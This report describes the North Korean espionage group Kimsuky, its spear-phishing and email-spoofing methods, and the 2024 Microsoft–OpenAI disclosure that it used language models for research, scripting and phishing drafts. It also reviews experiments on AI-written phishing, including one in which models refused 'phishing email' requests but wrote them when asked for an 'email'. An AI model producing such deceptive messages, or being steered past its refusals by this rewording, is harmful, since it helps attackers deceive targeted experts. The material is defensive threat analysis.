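# Kimsuky (Emerald Sleet) and its use of OpenAI's models for phishing and research, disclosed in 2024

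## How Kimsuky worked before the disclosure

Kimsuky is a North Korean hacking group that spies on people who study North Korea or make policy towards it. It has been active since at least 2012 and does much of its work by email. Governments and security companies had already described its methods in some detail by February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that the group had been using large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to support its spying.

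### Who Kimsuky is

The name Kimsuky dates from September 2013, when the Russian security company Kaspersky (2013) described a spying campaign against eleven organisations in South Korea and two in China. The targets included South Korea's Ministry of Unification, a defence research institute and a shipping company. The malware sent its reports to two Hotmail accounts, which the attackers had registered under the names "kimsukyang" and "Kim asdfa". The group's name comes from those accounts, according to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky reveals Kimsuky operation that is targeting South Korea*.

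Kaspersky suspected North Korea on the basis of four technical and behavioural clues. The targets were the sort that would interest Pyongyang. A file path left inside the program contained Korean words. The attackers connected from ten internet addresses in Jilin and Liaoning, Chinese provinces whose internet providers, Kaspersky believed, also ran lines into North Korea. The malware switched off security software from only one company, South Korea's AhnLab. No single clue is strong evidence on its own, since an impostor could plant Korean words and many people in Jilin speak Korean. Kaspersky wrote only that the clues together made it possible to "surmise" a North Korean origin.

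Later attributions are firmer, but still vary in confidence. Mandiant, a US security company owned by Google, had tracked the group since 2018 and named it APT43 in March 2023. *Mandiant details prolific North Korean cyber-espionage group* (Raynel, 2023) reports that the company had high confidence that the group serves the North Korean regime, but only moderate confidence that it belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. Mandiant's own summary, *APT43* (Plan, Ta and colleagues, 2023), points to a match between the information the group collects and the RGB's purpose.

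Governments make the same link without the grading. In June 2023, six US and South Korean agencies placed Kimsuky under an element of the RGB in a joint advisory, *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (FBI, 2023). Three US agencies named that element as the 63rd Research Center in a second advisory, *North Korean Actors Exploit Weak DMARC Security Policies to Mask Spearphishing Efforts* (FBI, 2024). The US Treasury sanctioned Kimsuky on 30 November 2023 for gathering intelligence to support North Korea's strategic aims (The Korea Times, 2023). Neither advisory gives evidence for the group's place in the RGB, so outsiders have to take it on trust.

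Kimsuky has many names because each security company names the activity it can see. Analysts group incidents that share tools, servers or habits, and name the cluster once they have enough evidence. Microsoft called its cluster Thallium and then Emerald Sleet. The email security company Proofpoint uses TA427, and the security company CrowdStrike uses Velvet Chollima.

These labels are not exact synonyms. CrowdStrike's label covers three groups that Microsoft tracks separately (Emerald Sleet, Ruby Sleet and Opal Sleet), and CrowdStrike dates the activity from 2010. Microsoft says that Emerald Sleet "overlaps with" Kimsuky. The US non-profit MITRE warns in *Kimsuky* (2019), an entry in its public catalogue of hacking groups, that definitions of North Korean groups overlap a good deal. Some researchers use one name, Lazarus Group, for all North Korean state hacking.

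Sources disagree less about what Kimsuky wants. CISA's *North Korean Advanced Persistent Threat Focus* (2020), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and two partners, says the group gathers intelligence on foreign policy and security on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy, and sanctions. Kimsuky usually targeted experts, think tanks and South Korean government bodies. Its priorities can change with the regime's needs. Plan and colleagues found that it turned to health organisations for most of 2021, probably because of the pandemic. The group also steals enough cryptocurrency to pay for its own servers, which spares the state the expense.

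### From the first email to the stolen file

Kimsuky's main method is spear phishing, in which it sends deceptive messages written for a particular person to obtain information or passwords or to get malware opened. According to a 2023 account by the FBI and its partners, Kimsuky's operators begin by searching public sources for people worth approaching, and mailboxes they have already broken into for work files, contact lists and personal details. A stolen mailbox gives them a real person's signature, acquaintances and past correspondence to reuse. The agencies stress this because many analysts assume they have nothing worth stealing, even though an analyst's account is useful for reaching somebody more important.

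The operators next adopt an identity, usually that of a living person the target may know, such as a journalist, a professor or a think tank researcher. Proofpoint's *From Social Engineering to DMARC Abuse* adds that the group most often posed as staff of think tanks and non-governmental organisations, and that it imitated people from institutions including the Stimson Center, the Atlantic Council and the Wilson Center. Researchers regularly get requests from strangers for comments, papers and conference talks, so a fake one does not stand out.

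The first email is often harmless. In October 2022, Daniel DePetris, a US foreign affairs analyst, received an email commissioning an article that seemed to come from Jenny Town, the director of the think tank 38 North. He learned it was fake when he contacted Town with follow-up questions, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2022). She had not requested anything and was also a target. About three weeks later, somebody impersonated DePetris and offered other people $300 to review a manuscript on North Korea's nuclear programme.

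The sample emails in the 2023 advisory suggest that the operators worked from templates. In one, a supposed journalist asks an expert whether Pyongyang would test a nuclear weapon soon after China's party congress, whether a quieter approach to North Korean aggression might be warranted, and whether Japan would raise its defence budget. In another, a supposed think tank fellow offers about $480 for a 1,200-word article and repeats the three questions word for word. Emails that Reuters reviewed also mention the "quieter" approach. The operators also had a program for generating such emails. The agencies reproduce its input form, which has fields for the subject, the sender's name and address, and the destination link.

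If the target does not answer, Kimsuky tends to send a reminder within two or three days. If the target answers, the correspondence can go on for weeks or months. A second person, invented or impersonated, may join in, which draws attention away from the first. Proofpoint also saw the group switch a conversation back and forth between a target's work and private addresses, probably to get around the filters on the work account.

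An operation can then go one of two ways. In the first, the operators collect what the expert writes. Town told Reuters that some analysts handed over full reports or manuscript reviews before they realised what had happened. James Elliott of Microsoft's threat intelligence centre said that the attackers were having "a ton of success with this very, very simple method", and that they never paid anyone the promised fees. This method is quicker than breaking into an account and reading the mail, and it gives security software nothing to scan. The regime also gets the expert's own view of where policy is heading, without having to infer it from stolen papers.

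In the other, a later email contains something harmful. The CISA advisory describes an early version, in which attackers posing as South Korean reporters invited experts to a television interview over Skype. Once an expert agreed, they sent a document containing malware, then cancelled shortly before the interview. In a sample from 2023, the bait is a survey offering 300,000 won. An expert who accepts receives a password-protected payment form, and the password helps keep antivirus software from inspecting the file. The document typically asks the reader to enable macros, small programs embedded in it, which quietly open a connection to the attackers' computers.

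Some targets instead get a link to a copy of a familiar login page, where they type in their passwords. The operators can then use a password to make the account forward all its mail to them. They sometimes send a thank-you note afterwards.

The sources differ on how often Kimsuky used malware. In 2020 the US agencies called the malicious attachment Kimsuky's most observed tactic. Elliott dated the start of emails that simply asked for opinions to January 2022, while Proofpoint dated it to 2023. The 2023 advisory describes a harmful follow-up as the usual course and the expert's answers as an added benefit, whereas Proofpoint found that the group rarely used malware. Proofpoint limited this finding to the activity it could see, and a government presumably hears more about the cases that ended badly, so each may be right about its own sample. When the group wants only an opinion, the attack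 consists entirely of correspondence, so a tool that writes letters would plausibly appeal to it.

### Warning signs and forged senders

The 2023 advisory has a list of ten warning signs. Two of them concern language: emails in English sometimes have awkward sentences or wrong grammar, and emails may contain Korean dialect that only North Koreans use. The other eight would survive a perfect translation:

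- a harmless first message, with the dangerous link or document in a later one
- genuine text from an earlier victim's correspondence
- a recipient who works on policy in the region, holds a high security clearance or serves in the military
- a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) that resembles a news outlet's but does not match it
- a small misspelling of a real person's name or address
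- a document that requires a click on "Enable Macros"
- a second approach within days of an unanswered first one
- official business from an unofficial email service

Some of Kimsuky's phishing emails contained grammatical errors. One sample has the phrase "in a New Worlds", and in another the sender thanks an expert "for replying me your kind answers". But the agencies wrote that such errors appeared "sometimes", and DePetris thought the emails he received, which included think tank logos, were "quite sophisticated". Messages that reused a real person's old email also reproduced that person's English. The US agencies still listed awkward English as a warning sign in May 2024.

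That second advisory is mostly about forged sender addresses rather than the wording of the emails. The "From" line of an email is only text, so a sender can enter somebody else's address. Three checks exist to catch this. SPF compares the server that sent a message with a list of servers that the domain's owner has approved. DKIM tests a cryptographic signature. DMARC then compares the domain that passed those tests with the domain in the "From" line. The owner of the "From" domain publishes a policy on whether the receiving server should reject a mismatched message, quarantine it as probable spam, or take no action.

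Around the turn of 2024, in an example described by the FBI and its partners, Kimsuky sent US officials and others an invitation to a conference on US policy towards North Korea, with a $500 speaker's fee. The operators had apparently got into a university's email system and sent the message from there. It therefore passed SPF and DKIM checks as genuine university mail, but its "From" line gave a think tank's address. DMARC detected the mismatch, but the think tank had set its policy to "none", so the invitation still reached the inbox. A separate "Reply-To" field, which few people look at, directed replies to an account that Kimsuky controlled.

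In a November 2023 case, the operators used the real domain of a news organisation that had no DMARC policy. In a postscript, they said the journalist's work account would soon be blocked for a while and asked for replies to a personal account.

Proofpoint found that, besides forging exact domains, the group used lookalike domains, such as "nknevvs" for the news site NK News, and accounts at free email services in the name of the person it was imitating. From February 2024, Proofpoint also saw invisible images in the group's emails. When a recipient opened a message, the image loaded from the attackers' server, and they learned that the address was active, when the email was opened and roughly what kind of computer the recipient was using.

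Rewriting an invitation with a language model does not change a think tank's DMARC setting, and the remedies don't depend on the email's wording either. Domain owners can switch their policy to "quarantine" or "reject", which makes exact forgeries much harder but does little about lookalike domains. The 2023 advisory recommends that recipients call the supposed sender by phone or video if they still have doubts, since North Korean operators are known to avoid both.

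### Language models, hosted and local

A large language model (LLM) produces text or computer code in response to written instructions, called prompts. A person can ask an LLM to draft a letter in fluent English, explain a software flaw or correct a script, even if they could not do these things unaided.

How much anyone besides the user can know about such requests depends on where the model runs. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, runs on its provider's computers, so every prompt and reply passes through them. The provider can therefore keep records, compare users' accounts with what investigators know about a hacking group, train the model to refuse certain requests, and shut a user out. Microsoft listed disabling accounts, terminating services and limiting access among its possible responses to state hackers, and promised to alert other providers when it found such hackers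 on their systems. But the provider can't see what happens once the user copies the text out and sends it from somewhere else, and a spy's request for a courteous interview invitation looks much like a reporter's.

A local model runs from downloaded files on hardware that the user has to supply. The developer sees no prompts and has no account to close, and a user with enough skill can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests.

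## What Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in separate blog posts that five state-linked hacking groups had been using OpenAI's models and that their accounts had been disabled. Kimsuky, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, was the only North Korean group among the five. Both companies thought the models had given the hackers few new capabilities.

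There is little public evidence about Kimsuky's use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) has one sentence on what the group did. Microsoft wrote two paragraphs and a list of four uses. The same day, it repeated the main points in a report for customers, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), without adding evidence.

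### How the companies found the accounts

Microsoft tracks more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them working for states, and studies the online identities and infrastructure that each one uses. For this investigation, Microsoft collected data on activity from infrastructure it had already tied to known hackers and shared it with OpenAI. OpenAI looked for misuse of its own services and terminated the accounts it identified.

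Neither company explained what tied a particular account to Kimsuky. Attack infrastructure usually means servers, domains and internet addresses, so one plausible link is a ChatGPT login from an address that Kimsuky had used for phishing. OpenAI wrote that its investigators use its models to pursue leads and analyse how hackers behave on its platform, but did not say whether they did so in this case.

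Identifying accounts by the addresses they connect from helps when the prompts themselves look innocent. A request for a list of nuclear policy experts is more suspicious when it comes from a server that sends phishing emails. But an operator who connected from an address Microsoft did not know could easily have escaped notice, so the closed accounts may have been only part of Kimsuky's use. OpenAI conceded that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse. The disclosure also rests heavily on Microsoft's attribution. If Microsoft had linked a server to the wrong group, OpenAI could have been right to close an account but wrong to attribute it to Kimsuky.

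### What Kimsuky asked the models for

Microsoft sorted Kimsuky's requests into four kinds, and each fits a step in the group's usual operations.

The operators asked for help finding think tanks, government organisations and experts on North Korea, with a focus on defence or the nuclear weapons programme. Kimsuky begins a spear-phishing operation with this sort of research, which it already had other ways to do. According to MITRE's *Kimsuky (G0094)*, a list of the group's known techniques, it has searched Google for geopolitical trends, watched potential victims on Twitter and read its targets' websites.

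OpenAI described the same searches more broadly, as looking for experts and organisations "focused on defense issues in the Asia-Pacific region". The two descriptions are compatible, since Korea is in the region, but a specialist on Taiwan's navy would fit only OpenAI's. OpenAI held the records of its own service and may have stayed closer to what the operators typed, or it may have summarised more loosely. The broader description is at least believable, because the FBI and its partners had warned in a 2023 advisory that Kimsuky also approached officials who worked on China and Southeast Asia.

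Kimsuky also used the models to draft text. Microsoft wrote that the text "would likely be for use in spear-phishing campaigns" against people with regional expertise, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it "could be used" for phishing. Microsoft's judgement presumably draws on what it knew of the group's habits. In its report for customers, Microsoft described an influx of "perfectly written emails" from attackers with access to AI, but it did not connect any of them to Kimsuky.

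The third kind of request was for basic scripting and technical help. Microsoft's example is a script for "programmatically identifying certain user events on a system", and it says the group also wanted help with troubleshooting and understanding web technologies. OpenAI mentioned only "basic scripting tasks". Microsoft did not reveal what the scripts were for, and system administrators write similar ones every day. A script that detects sign-ins, for example, could be useful to malware already on a victim's computer, and knowledge of web technologies could help with building a fake login page, but these uses are guesses.

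Finally, Kimsuky asked about publicly known software flaws. Operators use this knowledge later in an operation, when they try to get malware running on a target's computer.

### Follina

Microsoft identified one of those flaws as CVE-2022-30190, better known as Follina. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a software flaw.) Follina involved the Microsoft Support Diagnostic Tool, a Windows troubleshooting program that other programs could start through a special link.

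Tenable's *CVE-2022-30190* describes how a malicious Word document could abuse this. The document linked to a web page, which Word loaded. The page then used the special link to start the diagnostic tool, which ran the attacker's commands in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. The commands ran with the same privileges as Word. Microsoft (2022) warned that this could let an attacker install programs, read or delete data, and create new accounts.

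This would likely interest Kimsuky because its malicious documents typically depended on the reader clicking "Enable Macros", whereas a Follina document launched the attack when the reader opened it, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Threat Actors Exploiting Follina Vulnerability*. But by default, Office opens documents from the internet in Protected View, which blocked the attack, so the operators usually would have had to persuade the reader to leave that mode.

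Follina had also been public for a long time when Kimsuky is likely to have asked about it. Attackers had been using it since at least April 2022. On 27 May a researcher, nao_sec, posted on Twitter about a strange document that somebody in Belarus had submitted to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, analysed the attack and named it. Microsoft published the CVE number on 30 May. A Chinese group was among those exploiting the flaw before a patch existed, and on 1 June users could still only switch off the special link, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *"Follina" Microsoft Support Diagnostic Tool Vulnerability* (2022). Microsoft released the patch on 14 June and a further fix on 12 July.

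OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so if Kimsuky put its questions to ChatGPT, the patch had been available for at least five months when it asked.

The questions show that Kimsuky was interested in the flaw, but not that it discovered anything, that a model wrote a working attack, or that the group ever used Follina. Students and security staff also ask how famous flaws work. But a published flaw can still be useful to an attacker, because many computers go unpatched for a long time. MITRE records that Kimsuky has broken into systems through a 2020 flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server and has obtained attack code for other known flaws. Its questions about Follina could have been preparation for something similar. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) repeated the example but added nothing about what Kimsuky did with the answers.

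### The other four groups

Kimsuky mostly wanted the same kinds of help from OpenAI's models as the other groups did. The table combines the two companies' descriptions and uses Microsoft's names for the groups.

| Group | Linked to | Information sought | Coding help | Text for deceiving people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) | North Korea | Experts and think tanks; known flaws | Basic scripts, web technologies | Likely spear-phishing text |
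| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | How malware can evade detection | App and web code; code to evade detection | Phishing emails |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Satellite communications and radar | Basic scripts | None reported |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Companies, security tools, flaws | Scripts and debugging | Likely phishing text |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Intelligence agencies, notable people | Finding and fixing errors | None reported |

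The Iranian group most closely resembles Kimsuky because it also relied on deceiving people. Microsoft described individual emails drafted for the Iranian group but none for Kimsuky. One was made to look as if it came from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built.

Some press reports blurred these differences. The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* lists the North Korean and Iranian uses together, including code to evade detection, which Microsoft reported only for the Iranian group. Neither company's post includes figures that would support ranking the countries by use, but the Associated Press report *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI* (Bajak, 2024) describes Iran and North Korea as the main users.

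### Microsoft's categories and principles

Microsoft gave each use a label, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance". It wanted to work these labels into two public catalogues run by MITRE: ATT&CK, which covers hackers' techniques in general, and ATLAS, which covers threats to AI systems. With a common vocabulary, one company's sightings would be easier to compare with another's. An appendix to the post lists nine categories of LLM use:

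- reconnaissance, or gathering information about technologies and their possible weaknesses (reported for Kimsuky)
- scripting, including basic tasks and troubleshooting (reported for Kimsuky)
- development of tools and programs, including malware
- social engineering, including translation and messages meant to manipulate a target (reported for Kimsuky)
- vulnerability research (reported for Kimsuky)
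- payload crafting, or creating and refining the malicious code that an attack delivers
- anomaly detection evasion, or making malicious activity look normal
- security feature bypass, for example getting past two-factor authentication
- resource development, which covers modifying tools and planning operations

Microsoft based the list in its appendix partly on "other potential misuse of AI", not only on what the five groups had done. It assigned four of the categories (development, payload crafting, security feature bypass and resource development) to none of the groups. Two labels it used for the Chinese groups are missing from the appendix, one for commands used after a break-in and one for technical translation.

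Microsoft also applies its categories loosely. It defines reconnaissance in terms of technologies, but Kimsuky's reconnaissance was a search for people and institutions. Only Kimsuky received the "vulnerability research" label, but Charcoal Typhoon also asked about vulnerabilities, and Microsoft classed that as reconnaissance. The label is therefore poor evidence that Kimsuky had an unusual interest in software flaws.

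On 11 March 2024, less than a month after the disclosure, MITRE created an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, which the security company Y-Security reproduces in *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence*. MITRE filed Kimsuky's searches for think tanks and questions about flaws under existing headings for searching public sources. It added a separate technique only in March 2026, in *Query Public AI Services* (2026), with Kimsuky's search for experts as one of two examples. MITRE warns there that a target can do little to prevent or detect such queries, because they happen outside its own network. The AI provider is therefore best placed to notice them.

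In the same post Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with state hackers and the criminal gangs it tracks:

1. Microsoft will disrupt any use of its own AI services by such a group.
2. Its alerts to other AI providers will include the relevant data, so that they can check the finding and act under their own policies.
3. It will regularly exchange information with others about how these groups use AI.
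4. It will tell the public what it has found and done, "as appropriate".

Microsoft's rule on disrupting activity depends on who the user is, regardless of what they ask for. Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters that the company did not want known hackers to have the technology "independent of whether there's any violation of the law" or of its terms of service (Arab News, *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran*, 2024). This makes sense for a group like Kimsuky, because most of its reported requests would have been harmless from another user. But Microsoft can enforce the rule only against users it recognises. It also did not extend the ban to its search engine, Bing, so an operator without an AI account could still use Bing to look up a think tank's staff.

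OpenAI similarly committed to disrupting state hackers, sharing information and reporting publicly. It also said it would use what it learned from such misuse to improve its safeguards.

### What the companies left out

Neither post contains the following details about Kimsuky:

- **The number of accounts, or how much the group used them.** Reuters asked about both, and neither Burt nor Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, would answer.
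- **The dates.** Microsoft wrote that the group was highly active throughout 2023, but this refers to its hacking in general. MITRE's entry on Kimsuky, in a copy kept by Y-Security (2019) and last modified in November 2025, does date the use of LLMs to 2023.
- **The prompts.** The companies described them only in summary.
- **The outputs.** Without them, nobody outside can judge whether the scripts worked or the drafts were any good.
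- **Refusals.** Microsoft mentioned only one case, in which a model declined to help Salmon Typhoon develop potentially malicious code. Whether a model ever turned Kimsuky down is unknown.
- **The model versions.** OpenAI named GPT-4, but only when discussing earlier tests of what its models could do for attackers.
- **A phishing message that Kimsuky sent.** Neither company connected any model's text to an email in a target's inbox.

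The companies may have had good reasons to withhold some of this, since details of the accounts could have helped Kimsuky work out how Microsoft had spotted the group. But outsiders cannot check the attribution or the judgement that the drafts were "likely" meant for spear phishing. The agreement between the two posts is only weak confirmation, because both came from the same joint investigation.

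The most serious gap is probably the lack of an example phishing email. With even one, researchers could have compared it with the samples in the 2023 advisory, including their awkward English, and asked the recipient whether it was convincing.

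## How much did the models help?

Microsoft and OpenAI judged that the models had helped Kimsuky and the other four groups only a little. Later experiments suggest that a group like Kimsuky has most to gain from writing more and better phishing emails, rather than from new hacking abilities. But no public evidence measures how much Kimsuky itself gained.

### The companies' case

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the post that announced the findings, describes AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers. Microsoft and OpenAI had not seen "particularly novel or unique" techniques, or found any significant attack that used the models they monitored closely. Microsoft said it published the findings to expose attackers' "early-stage, incremental moves".

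The models could still have helped a good deal, even though Microsoft reported no novel techniques or significant attacks. A fake interview request is an old technique, so it would not count as novel however many experts answered it. Microsoft also did not define "significant", and an analyst emailing an opinion to a supposed journalist may never be counted as an attack.

OpenAI wrote that the five groups' activity was consistent with earlier tests of GPT-4, which had found that the model offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks compared with publicly available tools that do not use AI. OpenAI based its assessment on those tests, which it had run about a year earlier, and did not measure what the hackers achieved.

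OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) summarises the tests. The company hired outside security experts as red-teamers, people who try to misuse a system in order to find its weaknesses. They examined two areas:

- **Software flaws.** GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the program's code was short enough for the model to take in at once. It did poorly at building working attacks from them.
- **Deceiving people.** The experts tried GPT-4 on choosing targets and on two kinds of phishing. It was unreliable at listing targets and at using recent information. But when the experts supplied background on a target, it was "effective in drafting realistic social engineering content". One of them used it to write tailored emails to a company's employees.

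The second result applies closely to Kimsuky. The group reads its victims' mail, so it often has the background that GPT-4 lacked. "Limited" is therefore a fair summary of the red-teamers' findings on hacking, but a less fair one for phishing.

OpenAI's comparison with non-AI tools also makes more sense for code than for letters. An attacker can download a program that scans for software flaws, but before language models, no comparable tool could write a courteous, well-informed letter to a nuclear policy expert. That took a person with good English and some time. The summary doesn't report how much time GPT-4 saved the red-teamers in drafting phishing emails, or whether the emails deceived anyone.

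### Reactions in 2024

None of the three outside experts Bajak quoted in that day's Associated Press report disputed the companies' judgement. Edward Amoroso, a New York University professor and former security chief of AT&T, accepted that the threat might not be immediately obvious, but predicted that language models would become "one of the most powerful weapons in every nation-state military's offense". Amit Yoran, the head of Tenable, thought hackers were bound to use the models once companies had released them.

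Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why companies did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, but such training works only when a request looks malicious, and most of Kimsuky's reported requests did not.

Pashankar (2024), in *Nation-State Hackers Use AI to Boost Cyber Operations*, called the findings the biggest sign yet that state-backed spies were using publicly available AI to improve their methods. Security experts had warned that such use would help hackers gather intelligence, seem more credible to targets and break into networks faster.

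Some online commenters saw the disclosure as tangible evidence of a kind of misuse that AI safety researchers had long predicted. One found it suspicious that all five groups came from countries at odds with the United States. Another was surprised that state hackers would use a commercial service at all, given their own resources. Even well-funded hackers, though, might find a ready-made tool more convenient for writing routine emails.

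### What counts as help

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than with other available tools. A model could provide it by giving operators a new ability, letting each do more work, or making their text more convincing in a foreign language.

There is little sign that the models gave Kimsuky a new ability. It was finding experts, writing to them, running scripts and exploiting published flaws before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's phrase "limited, incremental" best describes the help it got.

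The other two gains, speed and better English, are harder to dismiss. Neither gives an operator a new ability, but one who can write twice as many emails may get twice as many replies, and one whose English no longer puts readers off may also get more. Experiments with AI-written phishing emails have measured the gain in speed but offer only indirect evidence on the gain in English.

### Experiments on AI-written phishing

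*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, late 2024) reported a trial with 101 volunteers, recruited mainly around universities. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. The researchers divided them at random into four groups. One group received an ordinary phishing email and another an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an automated tool searched the web for each person and wrote them a personal email. In one of these two groups, a human could correct the emails.

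In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) describe a later, much larger trial that targeted all 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for each email address, built a profile of the person and wrote an email to match. They ran small models on their own hardware, as an attacker might for secrecy. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalized emails by hand from the same kind of information.

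| Type of email | Clicked, 2024 trial | Clicked, 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Ordinary phishing, written by a model | not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, written by human experts | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, written by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, written by a model with human corrections | 56% | not tested |

In both trials, targeted emails from a model did much better than ordinary phishing. The trials had different results on whether a model can match an expert, probably because they made different comparisons. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading hosted model at the time, and their experts wrote a single email for the whole group. Czybik and colleagues used weaker models, and their expert tailored every email. The 2024 groups also had only about 25 people each, so one more click moves the rate by four points,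 and the identical 54% figures are weak evidence that the model and the experts were equally good.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) later published the 2024 trial in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The article has the same participants and click rates as the trial, so it is not a second confirmation of the results.

The evidence on output per operator is stronger. When Heiding and colleagues researched four targets and wrote the emails by hand, they needed about 34 minutes per target, including 23 for research and 10 for writing. A person who only checked and corrected the tool's work needed less than three minutes. A fully automated email cost about four cents. In the 2026 trial, the expert had seven minutes per email, while the software took about 45 seconds and cost three cents. The expert wrote better emails, but at those rates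 an hour of the expert's work produced about two clicks, while an hour on one graphics processor produced about eight.

The trial by Heiding and colleagues is also relevant to McGraw's complaint. Most models refused to write a "phishing email", but usually complied when the researchers asked for an "email". The researchers concluded that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so stricter refusals would also hinder honest users.

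### Does better English matter?

None of these experiments tested how much a model helps someone who writes English as a foreign language, which is what would matter most for Kimsuky. The experts who wrote the human emails had no obvious language handicap. There is some indirect evidence from the 2024 trial, whose participants found the presentation of the AI-written emails, including spelling and grammar, as trustworthy as that of the experts' emails. An operator who writes "for replying me your kind answers" could presumably reach the same standard with a model's help.

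Good English is not enough, though. In the 2026 trial, a model's ordinary phishing email did no better than a person's. Emails did better when they used knowledge of the target, and two other studies from 2026 suggest the same.

In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 US workers to rate AI-written phishing emails containing different amounts of personal detail. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. The most personal ones could also draw on the reader's name, job and duties, and on a colleague and a shared project. With each of the three steps up in personal detail, the odds that a reader would choose to open the link rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled across all three. But wrong or vague details made readers suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails,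 and the more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. Both studies measured opinions, and participants in the first knew the emails were fake, so neither shows how many people would click in practice.

These results are partly favorable to Kimsuky, because a stolen mailbox supplies accurate details about colleagues and projects that a web search may get wrong. But the 2026 university trial found that people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on the model's emails. The researchers attribute this to the models paraphrasing rich material until the personal details became vague. Experts on North Korea tend to have long public records, so they may resemble this group most. A better model, or an operator who picks out the telling detail, might avoid the problem.

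### An illustration

The number of replies equals the number of messages sent times the reply rate, so gains in speed and persuasion multiply. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Case | Messages a month | Reply rate | Replies a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Model speeds up writing | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Model improves the text | 40 | 15% | 6 |
| Model does both | 80 | 15% | 12 |

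In the last case the operator gets three times as many replies without doing anything new. But the formula holds only if there is always another expert to write to. If only 240 people in the world are worth approaching, an operator who sends 80 messages a month will have written to all of them in three months instead of six. At a 10% reply rate, the operator gets 24 replies either way, only sooner. Raising the rate to 15% brings the total to 36. For a group with few possible targets, persuasive text may therefore be worth more than volume. The operator can approach people again under another name, but experts in a small field know one another and compare notes, as DePetris and Town did.

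The second limit is the work that follows a reply. Kimsuky's correspondence with a target can last for weeks or months. If each conversation takes ten hours, an operator with 80 hours a month can start at most eight, leaving four of the 12 replies unanswered. A model that halved the work per conversation would let the operator answer all 12. The experiments provide little evidence about this because they measured clicks or opinions about a single email and did not follow a long correspondence.

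### Why provider logs cannot settle it

A provider's records end with the model's reply, so they cannot show whether Kimsuky's operators sent a draft or whether anyone answered. The number of drafts therefore doesn't indicate how many experts the group deceived, if any.

A provider can study only the accounts it has tied to a hacking group, and this investigation began with infrastructure that Microsoft already knew about. That may partly explain why all five groups came from countries at odds with the United States, since a search that starts from known suspects will mostly find those same groups. Microsoft's statement about significant attacks is similarly limited because it covers only models that the two companies monitored closely, not other providers' models or models run locally.

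Measuring how much the models helped would require matching the drafts to emails that victims received, then comparing the reply rate with the rate the same operators got without a model. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published such a comparison. The logs are good evidence that Kimsuky found the models worth using, but they show little about how much it gained.

### Models since GPT-4

OpenAI's assessment applied to GPT-4 and was soon out of date for phishing. Czybik and colleagues summarise an early experiment with 112 people in which click rates reached 44% for emails written by GPT-4 and 79% for emails written by people trained in persuasion. Heiding and colleagues judged that 25% of the AI-written emails in a 2023 study needed no changes, compared with 71% in their own 2024 trial.

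Hacking ability has changed even more, given how poorly GPT-4 did at building attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two later OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in without human help in every completed run.

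## Kimsuky's use of AI after the bans, 2025 to 2026

Kimsuky appears to have kept using AI after the 2024 bans. Reports from 2025 and 2026 link the group, with varying confidence, to more ChatGPT accounts, a forged military ID, malware partly written by a model, and batches of decoy documents (harmless-looking files that victims see while malware runs). By August 2026 its operators were also experimenting with local models, which providers can't monitor. None of the reports describes a hacking ability that Kimsuky gained only through AI.

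### More accounts at OpenAI

In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a small cluster of accounts "potentially associated" with North Korean hackers, after a tip from an unnamed industry partner. According to OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025), some of the accounts behaved in ways "consistent with" Kimsuky. Others may have belonged to a second North Korean group, Stardust Chollima. This attribution is weaker than the one in 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft named Emerald Sleet without such qualifications.

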